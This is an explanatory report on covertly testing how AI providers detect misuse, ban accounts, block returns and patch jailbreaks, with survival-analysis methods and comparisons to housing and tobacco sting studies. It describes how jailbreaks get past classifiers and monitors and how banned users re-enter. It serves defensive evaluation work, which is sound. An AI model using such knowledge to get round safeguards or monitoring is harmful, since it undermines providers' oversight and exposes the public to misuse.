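# Covert tests of how AI providers detect, ban and patch against misuse

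## What account enforcement is and why approved testers rarely meet it

AI providers are companies that run models such as ChatGPT and Claude and sell access to them through a chat window or an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to a model. Their rules prohibit fraud, weapons development and threats, among other things. Account enforcement means detecting misuse, reviewing it, warning the user, suspending or banning the account, and blocking the user's return.

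Providers say these measures help keep capable models from people who would misuse them, but outsiders have few ways to check. The standard way to test an AI system's defences is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system, and the provider normally knows who they are. In a covert test, the staff and systems being tested get no warning. The tester opens an account as any customer would, breaks the rules and records what happens to the account.

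### One account, from sign-up to ban

Suppose Victor, an invented misuser, wants a chatbot to write messages for an investment scam. When he signs up, the provider typically sees an email address, perhaps a phone number, and the device and network he connects from. When he pays, it sees a card and a billing name. None of this yet distinguishes him from other customers. A provider could ask for more. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structured argument that an imaginary AI developer could use to show that misuse risk is low. The developer runs know-your-customer checks, like those banks use, so that a banned novice will struggle to open a new account and will probably attract suspicion by trying.

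The model refuses Victor's first request. He rewords it until he finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and the model writes his messages. The provider now usually has the whole exchange in its logs, including the failed attempts, but no person has read it.

Automated systems do the first review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort text into permitted and prohibited), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the fingerprints of known material. Some checks run while the model is answering and others run later. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes using both kinds against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's real-time classifiers can block an answer. Its offline monitors can outperform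 them because they don't have to keep pace with the conversation. A user like Victor could therefore get an answer and be flagged a day later.

Some investigations start with a tip from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that had used ChatGPT for investment, romance and other scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

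A human reviewer comes next. At OpenAI the reviewer sees the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the account's behaviour over time, and can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. Here somebody has to tell Victor from a novelist writing about a swindler. (OpenAI wrote this about violence in particular, and did not spell out whether a scam gets the same attention.)

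Providers respond to confirmed violations in different ways. OpenAI's guide for developers describes an automatic process that at present covers risky biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that starts with a temporary suspension, then issues a warning, then a ban, with human review and a report to the authorities in the worst cases. Anthropic built a milder option, which is to switch off its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. At this stage the provider mainly learns whether the violations stop.

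Victor might also have reached the model through another company's app, in which case the provider sees that company's account rather than his. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, to every request. OpenAI can then block one code without blocking the app's other customers. The app developer is responsible for preventing Victor from opening a second account with the app.

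Suppose the provider bans Victor. OpenAI aims to revoke access "immediately" once it has determined that a bannable offence occurred. That target doesn't cover the days or weeks between his first violation and the reviewer's decision, when he was getting his messages written. OpenAI may also ban his other accounts and take steps to detect new ones, and he can appeal. If he signs up again with different details, the provider has to connect the new account to the old one, or it will treat him as a new customer with no past violations.

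A jailbreak still works after the user who found it is banned, and anyone else who knows it can use it. Patching means changing the model or its classifiers so that the trick stops working. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, and that deeper weaknesses would take weeks to months. Building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes an hour or two, though deployment can add days. Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training a classifier on variations it generated of the attacks in the older half. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while wrongful blocks on one set of harmless advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. All of this assumes that the provider has detected the jailbreak.

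### Refusing, noticing and removing

Victor's story involves three questions that people easily run together: whether the model refuses, whether the provider notices, and whether the user loses access.

Tests of refusal are the easiest to run, because they need only a model and a list of prompts. For the jailbreak scores in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI attacked the model directly, without the full set of production safeguards, and it says the scores measure one layer of protection. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks grades a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily they can find it. That is reasonable for grading techniques, but the score doesn't cover whether the provider would catch the person using the jailbreak, so it gives no information about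 Victor's account.

A good refusal score is weak evidence of good account enforcement, because separate systems handle enforcement. A model can refuse a request through training alone, without raising a flag or alerting a reviewer, and the user can keep trying. A jailbreak can also succeed and still reach a reviewer later. A refusal concerns one request, while OpenAI also runs systems that look for patterns that only appear across conversations. Even a flagged user may keep access, because a reviewer may dismiss the flag or the provider may only issue a warning.

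Some numbers show how much hangs on this. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier versions of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight prohibited questions, and only four got through all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, by Anthropic's estimate, and 50 on average. Is 50 hours a serious obstacle? Suppose that a real account survives ten hours of such attempts before a ban. Then the attacker has to go through about five accounts, and the difficulty of getting each new one matters a great deal. If the account would survive 100 hours, bans add nothing. (The ten and the 100 are made up. They are the sort of figure that a test of refusal can't supply.)

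What a model will do for someone can depend on whether the provider has already noticed them. OpenAI, for example, trained an additional adjustment into its GPT-6 Astra model for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester whose account is never flagged may therefore see somewhat different behavior from the model than a known offender would.

### Sanctioned red-teaming and exempted accounts

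The term "red team" comes from security, where it refers to a group *authorised* to emulate an adversary's attack (Longpre et al., 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). AI companies broadened the term to cover a wider range of flaws. In this report, sanctioned red-teaming is adversarial testing that the provider has approved and knows about. An exempted account is a tester's account that the provider has agreed not to suspend or ban.

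OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, is unusually explicit about the link between approval and exemption. Its *Red Teaming* policy bars anyone from red-teaming a model on the platform without prior approval. Applicants describe their research, the models and providers they plan to test, their techniques and their timeline, and approval generally takes five business days. OpenRouter says approval lets it coordinate with the providers and prevent the tester's account "from being flagged for policy violations". Testers who proceed without approval risk bans by the provider, restrictions on models and a ban from the whole platform.

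The clearest case at a large developer is OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. From May 2025 AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI disclosed in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. It had also switched off its account-banning system for the testers. OpenAI noted that real attackers would have none of these advantages. AISI can get similar freedom elsewhere. In an August 2026 account of an incident in its own testing, AISI said that as a trusted partner it can disable models' built-in filters, and that the test conditions did not reflect how the public gets the models.

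Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave government testers, including live classifier scores and details of its safeguards' architecture, but does not state whether the testers' accounts could be banned.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, are a mixed bag:

- Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 cover its infrastructure and code and leave jailbreaks out. Researchers must open accounts with an email address from the bounty platform and put their handle in a header on their requests. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, and makes no promise about suspension.
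- For a prize in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a vetted tester had to find one prompt that got answers to five prohibited biology questions without setting off moderation. That does test noticing, in part. When OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing programme in July, with a top reward of $50,000, it asked for applicants' names, existing ChatGPT accounts and a confidentiality agreement, and did not mention bans.
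- The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts reports of ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans. This is the nearest any of these programmes comes to account enforcement. It collects individual holes, though, and a pile of holes doesn't tell you how often bans work or how fast they come.

The documents prove that testers are exempt in a few important cases and leave the question open in others. Even without a formal exemption, a tester can usually be identified by a name on an application or a label on every request, and a reviewer who can see the label has no reason to treat that person like Victor. Researchers outside these arrangements risk being treated as misusers. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, looked at company practices when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. It found that well-meaning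 researchers had to wait on unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts. This problem is one source of the proposals for a safe harbour.

### Why providers exempt testers

Providers have good reasons not to ban approved testers. Skilled red-teamers are scarce, and providers want them to spend their time finding weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues point out that repeated bans leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more volatile. How much a tester finds then depends partly on how long they happen to keep an account, which has little to do with the strength of the safeguards. They propose leaving accounts open, telling testers when they *would* have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their scores, with a separate test to set the size of the penalty.

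With bans switched off, AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to fix faults in how it enforced its policies. The testers still learned something about enforcement. According to OpenAI, by the end, finding an attack that beat the whole moderation system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that monitoring would likely flag a real attacker and "eventually result in a ban".

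That is a sensible inference, and the flags are evidence about detection, but the ban is a prediction. No reviewer had to pick those flags out of a day's queue and decide to act on them, no tester tried to come back under another name, and "eventually" could mean an afternoon or a month. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitors on its bug-bounty systems to see how well the monitors spot people who get past its defences. This is worth doing, but it has a similar limit, because nearly everyone on a bounty system is attacking it, whereas Victor is one customer among millions.

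### Covert and live-fire

A test is *covert* if the staff being tested have not been told about it and the systems being tested have not been configured for it. It is *live-fire* if it runs on the system that serves real customers and the tester actually attempts the prohibited act. A test can have one property without the other, though people often assume they go together.

A researcher who attacks Anthropic's live systems under its bounty rules, with their handle in every header, is doing live-fire testing that is not covert. If a manager slipped a fabricated case into the reviewers' queue to see whether they caught it, the test would be covert because the reviewers wouldn't know about it, but it wouldn't be live-fire because nobody would have attempted anything prohibited on the live service. AISI's attacks on OpenAI's prototype safeguards were neither covert nor live-fire. A test has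 to be both to show what would happen to Victor, from the first violation to the attempted return.

OpenRouter requires testers to apply for approval and name the target providers in advance. It may tell those providers about the test, which would then no longer be covert. A tester who doesn't apply breaks OpenRouter's rules as well as the provider's, and if the account is then shut off, it may be hard to tell which company's enforcement caught it.

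## How to measure detection, bans and returns

In their method for estimating risk, Clymer and colleagues give testers a time penalty for bans instead of actually banning them. The method also makes assumptions about how providers enforce their rules on live accounts, and checking these requires a covert test.

### Charging testers for bans they never receive

The imaginary developer in the safety case starts with a set of harmful requests, written by experts to represent one route to large-scale harm. Testers try to get the model to answer them, in any order they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past safeguards.

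During this "main evaluation", the time penalty gives testers a reason to avoid bans. A "ban evaluation" sets the size of the penalty. In it, a different team tries to get past the know-your-customer checks that a banned user must pass to open a new account. Clymer and colleagues think the developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of checks, and that existing studies might already provide the figure.

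Suppose a tester works for 20 hours, gets six requests answered and would have lost three accounts along the way. If the ban evaluation puts the cost of a fresh account at eight hours, the developer records 44 hours instead of 20. If a fresh account really takes one hour, the right figure is 23. (I.e. nearly half of the recorded effort would be an error about bans. The numbers are invented, since the paper describes a method and has no measured cost of a ban.)

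The developer next fits a trend to all the testers' results and uses it to estimate how many would-be attackers would have the patience to carry on. The central step is one equation. Let *n* be the number of requests an attacker needs answered, *Q* the number they would get through per day with an unprotected model, and *E(n)* the days they would lose to safeguards, including the time charged for bans. Then

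p_protected(*n/Q* + *E(n)*) = p_unprotected(*n/Q*)

where each *p* is the chance that an attacker has succeeded after the number of days in the brackets. Take 30 requests at three a day, which is ten days' work with an unprotected model. If safeguards cost another 25 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 35 is what it would otherwise have been on day ten. Some people will put in ten days but not 35, and the developer credits the safeguards with stopping them. Only time counts in this model. A ban that frightened Victor into giving up altogether would earn no extra credit, which makes the estimate cautious in that respect.

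Claim C2.2.2 of the safety case, which covers the separate evaluations, is worded in two ways. The outline requires evaluations of "other safeguard components", such as account banning and rapid patching, to be conservative. The full argument covers only bans, and requires the developer to estimate conservatively how long they delay misusers and to account for that delay. "Conservative" means that errors should make the assistant look riskier than it is. An estimated delay of eight hours is therefore fine if real misusers need 12 hours to get back in, but not if they need one.

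The developer supports the claim by pointing out that the team in the ban evaluation is competent and has good incentives, and that experts have adjusted the team's result for illegal methods that a criminal could use but a tester can't. Both points concern how hard it is to get a new account, not whether the provider would have closed the old one at the time the main evaluation assumed.

### Patching in the evaluation

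An appendix to the paper discusses a different problem, caused by patching. The imaginary developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. A real attacker with a jailbreak that works on everything might need only a few answers before the next update, because they spend the rest of the day on other work. A tester has no other work and could get through all the requests in an afternoon.

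The developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after a tester has had a set number of requests answered, whichever comes first. The full safety case sets the number at three, because its experts judge that a novice couldn't make use of more than three answers in a day. Clymer and colleagues call this a conservative change, but that depends on the experts being right. If an attacker could make good use of 30 answers a day, patching after three would make the safeguards look stronger in the evaluation than they are in deployment.

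When testers rarely find jailbreaks, there are few chances to test patching. The appendix suggests that the developer edit each discovered jailbreak into several variants, give each variant to a different tester and treat each as a separate "what if" scenario. This gives a steadier estimate of how well a patch generalises. It doesn't address how the developer would have learned of the jailbreak in the first place, because testers submit every success for grading, while Victor keeps his to himself.

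### What the split takes for granted

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone with access from getting harmful output, from access safeguards, which keep people out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the rest effective over time. It allows developers to attack them all together or one by one. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case, points out that evaluating everything at once is often impractical. But safeguards tested separately still have to work together, and a covert test can check whether they do.

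The main evaluation assumes that a simulated ban corresponds to a ban in production. An automatic rule can trigger a simulated ban within a second, whereas a reviewer on the live service may not read the same messages until days later, and may then decide that they look like fiction. The main evaluation doesn't count the extra time this gives the misuser to work. A covert tester keeps going and records when access ends.

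The method also assumes that one team can measure how much a ban sets a user back and another team can add that figure to its own results. This works if the setback is about the same for every user and every return. But Victor's second account may share a card or a device with the first, and he will probably go straight back to the requests that got him banned, so the account may last only a fraction as long. He may also get better at returning. To find out which effect is stronger, the same tester has to be banned from the live service and return to it more than once.

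The same model may have different safeguards on different subscription tiers and platforms, so testing bans on a company's own website doesn't show what happens to someone who reaches the model through a reseller. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the governance research group GovAI, asks companies to report on each major configuration separately. According to GovAI, today's evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave gaps on access controls and on monitoring after release.

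Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They advise developers to run drills before deployment to practise responding to new weaknesses. A covert test is a drill that the staff don't know about. It can't replace the split evaluation, because it covers only a handful of accounts, while paid testers can produce thousands of hours of attacks. But it can show whether eight hours per ban is roughly right.

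### Four measures

A covert test of account enforcement can produce four numbers. Each depends on when the tester starts and stops timing, so two testers who choose different start or end points can get different results from identical accounts.

| Measure | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | The account's first violation | The provider's first sign of noticing it |
| Time to ban | The account's first violation | The account loses access |
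| Re-entry rate | The ban | The tester regains working access, or a stated period runs out |
| Time to patch | The first successful use of a weakness | The weakness stops working, including for accounts under no suspicion |

Time to detection starts at the first violation, meaning the first prohibited request the user sends, whether or not the model answers it. Counting from sign-up would add days of innocent use and make the provider look slower than it is. Counting from the first successful jailbreak would leave out the earlier failed attempts, which are often the easiest to notice.

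The tester has to decide in advance how to count temporary suspensions when measuring time to ban. If an account loses access on day 2, regains it on day 3 and loses it for good on day 9, its time to ban is either two days or nine, depending on the rule. It's best to record all three dates and report the permanent loss as the ban.

The re-entry rate is the share of banned testers who regain working access within a stated period. The period matters because half returning within a day indicates a much weaker defence than half returning within six months. A new account may be shut down before it gets an answer, so a reasonable standard for working access is that the account completes a fixed number of ordinary, permitted requests. The denominator should include everyone who was banned if the aim is to describe misusers in general, but only those who tried to return if the aim is to measure the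 strength of the barrier.

Time to patch is the hardest to measure accurately. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so one failed attempt doesn't prove that the provider has patched anything, and the tester needs several attempts on each date. The attempts also need to come from an account that the provider has no reason to suspect. A model may behave differently towards flagged users, as GPT-6 Astra can, and a tester on a flagged account could mistake that for a patch that applies to everyone. But each attempt is another violation and makes a ban more likely, so testers should use separate accounts to check for patches and to measure time to ban.

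A provider will usually report a shorter patching time than a tester measures, because the provider can only start counting when it learns of the weakness. Anthropic's estimate of one to ten days for adjusting its classifiers is one such figure. How much the difference matters depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation with example settings in which risk took three months to cross the danger threshold after a jailbreak defeated all the safeguards, so a developer that responded within one month was in time. They assume an attack that takes weeks of work with the model, and they leave open the problem of harms that someone could cause in a day or two.

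### Detection that nobody outside can see

An account that still works after a week of breaking the rules may or may not have been detected. The provider may never have noticed it. A classifier may have flagged it and a reviewer dismissed the flag. Or it may belong to a suspected fraud network, and an investigator is quietly watching it to find the other members. The chatbot keeps answering in all three cases, so the user can't tell them apart.

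A provider can detect misuse without showing any sign of it, and an outside tester cannot see this silent detection. A refusal does not show that the provider detected the misuse, because a model can refuse a request without the provider flagging it. The first visible sign is a warning, a restriction or a ban, so the time an outsider measures is an upper limit on the time to detection. If a warning arrives on day 6, the provider detected the misuse on day 6 or earlier. If no sign arrives, the tester can report that the provider did not visibly act, but should not write that it failed to detect the misuse.

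Approved testers can see much more than covert ones. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that links suspicious activity across sessions. In the last round of red-teaming, testers had a dashboard that showed whether the system had detected each request. Covert testers lack this feedback, which makes it much easier to find the monitor's weaknesses. Researchers who compare detection tools also have limited access. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested commercially available monitoring systems but not the ones that companies such as Anthropic run in-house, which were inaccessible, and reported that no public evaluations of those systems existed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes the lack of evidence partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions and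 to collect systematic data on how well they work.

The tester can keep a dated record of every violation and give the provider the list of accounts once the test is over. The provider then discloses when its systems first flagged each account, when a person looked at it and what that person decided. This would show whether a classifier missed the violation or a reviewer allowed it, and those faults have quite different remedies. The method relies on the provider to hand over complete logs, including any that reflect badly on it.

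### Ten accounts over 14 days

Suppose a tester opens ten accounts, breaks the rules on each and watches them for 14 days from the first violation. The provider bans one account on day 2, two on day 3 and one on day 7. The tester withdraws one account on day 5 because of an unrelated billing problem. Five accounts still work when the test ends.

The mean time to ban is misleading because it leaves out every account that the provider didn't ban. The four ban times add up to 15 days, so their mean is 3.75 days, but it would be wrong to conclude that the provider "bans misusers in under four days". A provider that banned one account on day 1 and ignored the other nine would have a better mean, of one day.

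The accounts without a ban are censored: observation ended before any ban happened, so we know only that the five survivors lasted at least 14 days and the withdrawn account at least five. The standard way to use this partial information is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of accounts surviving. At each ban, the previous estimate is multiplied by the share of accounts still under observation that survived.

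| Day | What happens | Accounts under observation just before | Estimated surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One ban | 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 3 | Two bans | 9 | 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 |
| 5 | One withdrawal | 7 | 0.70 |
| 7 | One ban | 6 | 0.70 × 5/6 = 0.583 |
| 14 | The test ends | 5 | 0.583 |

The withdrawal on day 5 doesn't lower the surviving share, because the provider banned no accounts that day. It does reduce the number of accounts under observation, so the ban on day 7 counts as one in six.

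So an estimated 58% of accounts survive two weeks of violations. The median time to ban is the day on which the surviving share falls to one half. That did not happen during the 14-day test, so the median can only be reported as "more than 14 days". The mean can be restricted to those 14 days and calculated as the area under the survival curve. On average, an account provided about 9.8 days of access (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.70 + 7 × 0.583), far more than 3.75.

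The estimate assumes that the withdrawn account was as likely to be banned as the others. Withdrawing it over a billing problem probably doesn't violate that assumption. If the tester had withdrawn it because a warning email arrived, it would have been the most likely to be banned next. Counting it as banned on day 5 lowers the surviving share at the end to 0.50 and makes the median day 7. Since how one account out of ten is counted determines whether there is a median, testers should set their reasons for withdrawal before they begin.

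A short test can also miss bans. OpenAI, for example, usually waits seven days between warning an account and cutting off its access, so an account warned on day 8 of a 14-day test would be banned just after the test ended and recorded as a survivor.

Counting the days until a ban is also a crude measure because it ignores how many violations an account committed. An account banned after three days could have committed five violations or five hundred, and one that sends a single bad request and then sits idle for 13 days will survive easily. A tester should therefore fix the number of violations per day and report how many each account committed before its ban.

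### What a few accounts can show

With only ten accounts, the 58% estimate is imprecise. A common approximate 95% interval runs from about 27% to 90%, so the provider could be catching most misusers within a fortnight or hardly any.

Smaller tests are less precise. If one of four accounts is banned, the observed ban rate is 25%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 81%. "Exact" means that the limits are calculated directly from the binomial formula, without an approximation that becomes unreliable in small samples. A test of four accounts would produce at least one ban only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.6%, and at most one ban only 2.5% of the time if it were 81%. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result. Four is a realistic number, since *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), from the US Congress's auditors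 at GAO, covered four chatbots.

If the four accounts are with four different companies, even that interval makes the test look more precise than it is, because it assumes that all four companies ban at the same rate. The company that issued the ban had only one account in the test, so the interval for its ban rate is 2.5% to 100%.

Here is how the interval narrows when the observed rate stays at 25%:

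| Bans | Accounts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.6% to 81% |
| 10 | 40 | 13% to 41% |
| 25 | 100 | 17% to 35% |

Comparing providers takes even more accounts. Suppose one company bans one of four accounts and another bans three of four. If four bans fell at random among the eight accounts, the split would be at least that uneven 49% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the second company bans more readily. Paired tests, in which the accounts match in all but one respect, can reveal more with few accounts.

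All of these calculations treat the accounts as independent, but they often aren't. In the ten-account example, two bans fell on day 3. The provider may have judged each account separately, or it may have caught one, noticed that the other used the same card, and closed both. In the second case, the two bans are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Using separate testers with separate devices and cards reduces the problem but costs more.

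Small tests can still disprove absolute claims. If one account openly breaks the rules for a month without any visible response, that disproves a claim that the provider *always* acts within a week, though one account isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

### Counting the returns

A ban that takes ten minutes to undo isn't worth much, however quickly it comes. Suppose that after each ban the user gets back in with probability *r*. They start with one account, have a second with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected number of accounts is therefore

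1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

With a re-entry rate of *r* = 0.8, a banned user goes through an average of five accounts, including the original. Halving the rate to 0.4 reduces the average to 1.7. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average to ten, so small changes in the rate matter a lot when it is already high.

The number of accounts per user varies widely around the average. At *r* = 0.8, one user in five never gets a second account, and about one in nine uses more than ten. Victor needs 50 hours of attempts and loses each account after ten hours, so he needs five accounts. That is the expected number, but his chance of getting that many is only 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

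The formula assumes that the provider eventually bans every account, that the user always tries again, that there is no deadline and that *r* never changes. Each of these assumptions can fail. Victor may finish his scam and leave, or lose interest. A provider that learns from every ban will lower *r* over time, while Victor's practice will raise it.

The formula understates the total number of accounts when some users are more likely to return than others, even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half of all banned users are persistent professionals with *r* = 0.95 and half are amateurs with *r* = 0.65. A tester who looks only at first bans will find that 80% return and conclude that users average five accounts each. The professionals actually average 20 and the amateurs 2.9, so the overall average is 11.4. The extra accounts belong to the professionals, whom a provider should worry about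 most.

Small samples make the expected number of accounts even more uncertain than the ban rate. If four of five banned testers get back in, the estimate of *r* is 0.8, with an exact 95% interval from about 28% to 99.5%. With those limits, the formula gives an expected number of accounts between 1.4 and 198. A covert test of this size should report "four of five returned within the period" without applying the formula.

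For the ban evaluation, the more useful result may be how long each return took. If Victor spends three hours on each of his four returns, bans add 12 hours to his 50. If each return takes 40 hours, they add 160, and he might well give up. Clymer and colleagues need this figure for their time charge, and testers who return after real bans can measure it directly if they also count the hours of those who tried and failed.

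### Why a test needs harmless accounts

A provider that banned every account would get a perfect time to ban. To rule this out, the tester also needs to measure wrongful bans, which are bans on control accounts that send only permitted requests but otherwise match the violating accounts as closely as possible, including in sign-up, payment, device and level of activity.

Controls also help explain the other results. Test accounts tend to look odd because they are new, may share an office network and are used heavily from the start. Suppose the provider bans four of ten violating accounts and three of ten controls. A tester without controls would conclude that the provider catches 40% of misusers, but the bans on controls make it more likely that the provider reacted mainly to how the accounts looked and detected few of the violations.

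Some of the controls should make legitimate requests that resemble misuse, since that is where mistakes happen. A novelist who asks how a swindler wins a victim's trust is a better test of a fraud reviewer than someone who asks for recipes. GovAI wants companies to report false-positive rates on harmless prompts, broken down by type of biological risk. Those rates are useful, but tests should also measure how often providers wrongly close accounts, because losing an account may end a biologist's project, while a blocked prompt wastes only a minute.

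Providers have so many customers that even a tiny error rate does a lot of harm. For example, a service might have a million users, 100 of whom are misusers. If the provider bans 40 of the misusers and one in a thousand of the other users, it wrongly bans about 1,000 people, or 96% of everyone it bans.

A covert test can't realistically detect a wrongful-ban rate as low as one in a thousand. If the provider bans none of 20 control accounts, the exact 95% interval for the wrongful-ban rate still extends to 17%. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,700 controls with no bans. A few dozen controls can show whether a provider frequently bans innocent accounts, and whether it bans violating accounts at a higher rate. The provider's record of successful appeals covers far more accounts, so it is more useful for studying rare errors, but it omits innocent customers who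 never appeal.

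## Mystery shoppers, matched pairs and false applicants

Researchers in the United States have sent false customers to landlords and estate agents since the 1970s. Others have used them to test tobacco shops, firms that sell ready-made companies, and a government insurance programme. All of them were testing whether an organisation follows the rules with someone it believes is a real customer.

The simplest covert test is mystery shopping, in which a researcher poses as a customer and records what happens. Georgetown University researchers who shopped incognito for health insurance encountered misleading and false claims, according to Law360's *'Secret Shoppers' Get ACA Plan Runaround*. One shopper's bad experience may be bad luck, but a field experiment adds enough structure to distinguish chance from usual practice.

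### From script to comparison

The researchers first pick organisations at random from a list, so that testers don't only visit places they already suspect. Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, explains that a good list can be hard to find. No reliable register covers every home for rent, so the designers of a national study in 1989 drew advertisements from Sunday newspapers. The first contact also has to look normal. Most mortgage brokers get their clients through referrals, so they would notice a sudden run of strangers.

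Next the researchers write a persona (the invented customer's household, job, employer and income) and a script for the customer's request. They should then assign personas to organisations at random. If they sent their most suspicious persona to the most suspicious-looking firms, they couldn't separate the persona's effect from the firm's. Researchers can't randomly assign a person's race, so housing researchers use a paired test, in which they match two real people on everything relevant except race and send both to ask about the same home.

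Each tester records the visit without knowing how the other was treated, and a third person compares the two records later. This keeps a tester who expects discrimination from adjusting their account to fit their partner's.

Most of the work goes into making the testers alike and keeping the test secret. *Fair Housing Testing* (Aranda and Sewell, 2015) describes how the Urban Institute, a research organisation, managed more than 13,000 paired tests. Its staff turned away applicants with family in the housing industry and kept the word "testing" out of recruitment material, because landlords who heard about the study could have behaved better until it ended. They paired testers by how outgoing or reserved they were. Testers trained for five or six hours and then did a full practice test. Later studies also capped the number of tests per person, so that one tester's manner couldn't sway the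 results.

### Matched pairs in the housing market

*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) is the latest national study of racial and ethnic discrimination to use this method. It covered more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each pair, one tester was white and the other was Black, Hispanic or Asian, and both presented themselves as clearly able to afford the home.

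Agents rarely refused to meet minority testers, and they nearly always told them about at least one home. The difference lay in how many homes they mentioned and showed:

| Testers | Renters told about | Renters shown | Buyers told about | Buyers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
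| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

A single customer could hardly detect this. In one test, an agent showed the white tester a two-bedroom apartment and gave him application details for that apartment and a one-bedroom. The Hispanic tester arrived two hours later and was told that nothing was available, which would have sounded like an ordinary answer without the first visit for comparison.

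It might even have been an honest one, if somebody had taken both apartments in those two hours. Researchers therefore report two figures. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester, on the assumption that those cases reflect chance. Ross gives an example from the 1989 study: when Black and white testers asked whether an advertised rental was available, the gross measure was 17.2% and the net measure 5.5%, so agents favoured the Black tester in 11.7% of tests. The gross figure alone could have overstated discrimination by a lot, because it includes chance differences. The net figure can understate it, because an agent who favours the minority tester may be deliberately keeping a white customer out of a minority neighbourhood.

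Ross describes a remedy called a sandwich test, which uses two white testers and one minority tester. Race can't explain a difference between the two white testers, so that difference measures chance directly.

A covert test of an AI provider could use the same design. Suppose a tester runs 50 sets of three accounts that all break the same rule. Each set has two identical domestic accounts and a third that differs only in being opened abroad. The provider bans the foreign account and spares the first domestic one in 20 sets, and it bans the second domestic account and spares the first in eight. Country then accounts for about 12 of the 20. The eight sets in which the identical accounts were treated differently also show how erratic enforcement is.

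### Counting sales to under-age buyers

Checks on tobacco sellers don't need matched pairs, because the shop should always refuse the sale. US federal law requires each state to survey a random sample of tobacco retailers every year and report the percentage that sell to people under 21. According to WFAE (2024), a North Carolina radio station, a state whose violation rate exceeds 20%, with a margin of error of three points either way, can lose up to a tenth of its federal grant for treating and preventing substance use. North Carolina's rate was 21.9% in the 2023 fiscal year.

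The raw rate is the number of shops that sold divided by the number checked. States then weight it, because some shops are more likely to be in the sample. Suppose a state has 1,000 city shops and 200 rural ones and checks 100 of each. Ten city shops and 30 rural shops sell. The raw rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. But each city shop in the sample represents ten shops and each rural shop represents two, so the estimate for the whole state is 160 out of 1,200, or 13%. Weighting often changes the rate much less than that. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025* gives a raw rate of 16.6% for 2024 and a weighted rate of 16.8%.

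A survey can also show where the failure happens. The California Department of Public Health (2024) found that 24.2% of shops in the state's 2024 survey didn't ask for identification. Of those shops, 70.6% sold, compared with 2.4% of the shops that did ask. These figures imply that about 19% of all shops sold, and that shops that didn't ask made roughly nine in ten of the illegal sales. The remedy is therefore to get clerks to ask for identification.

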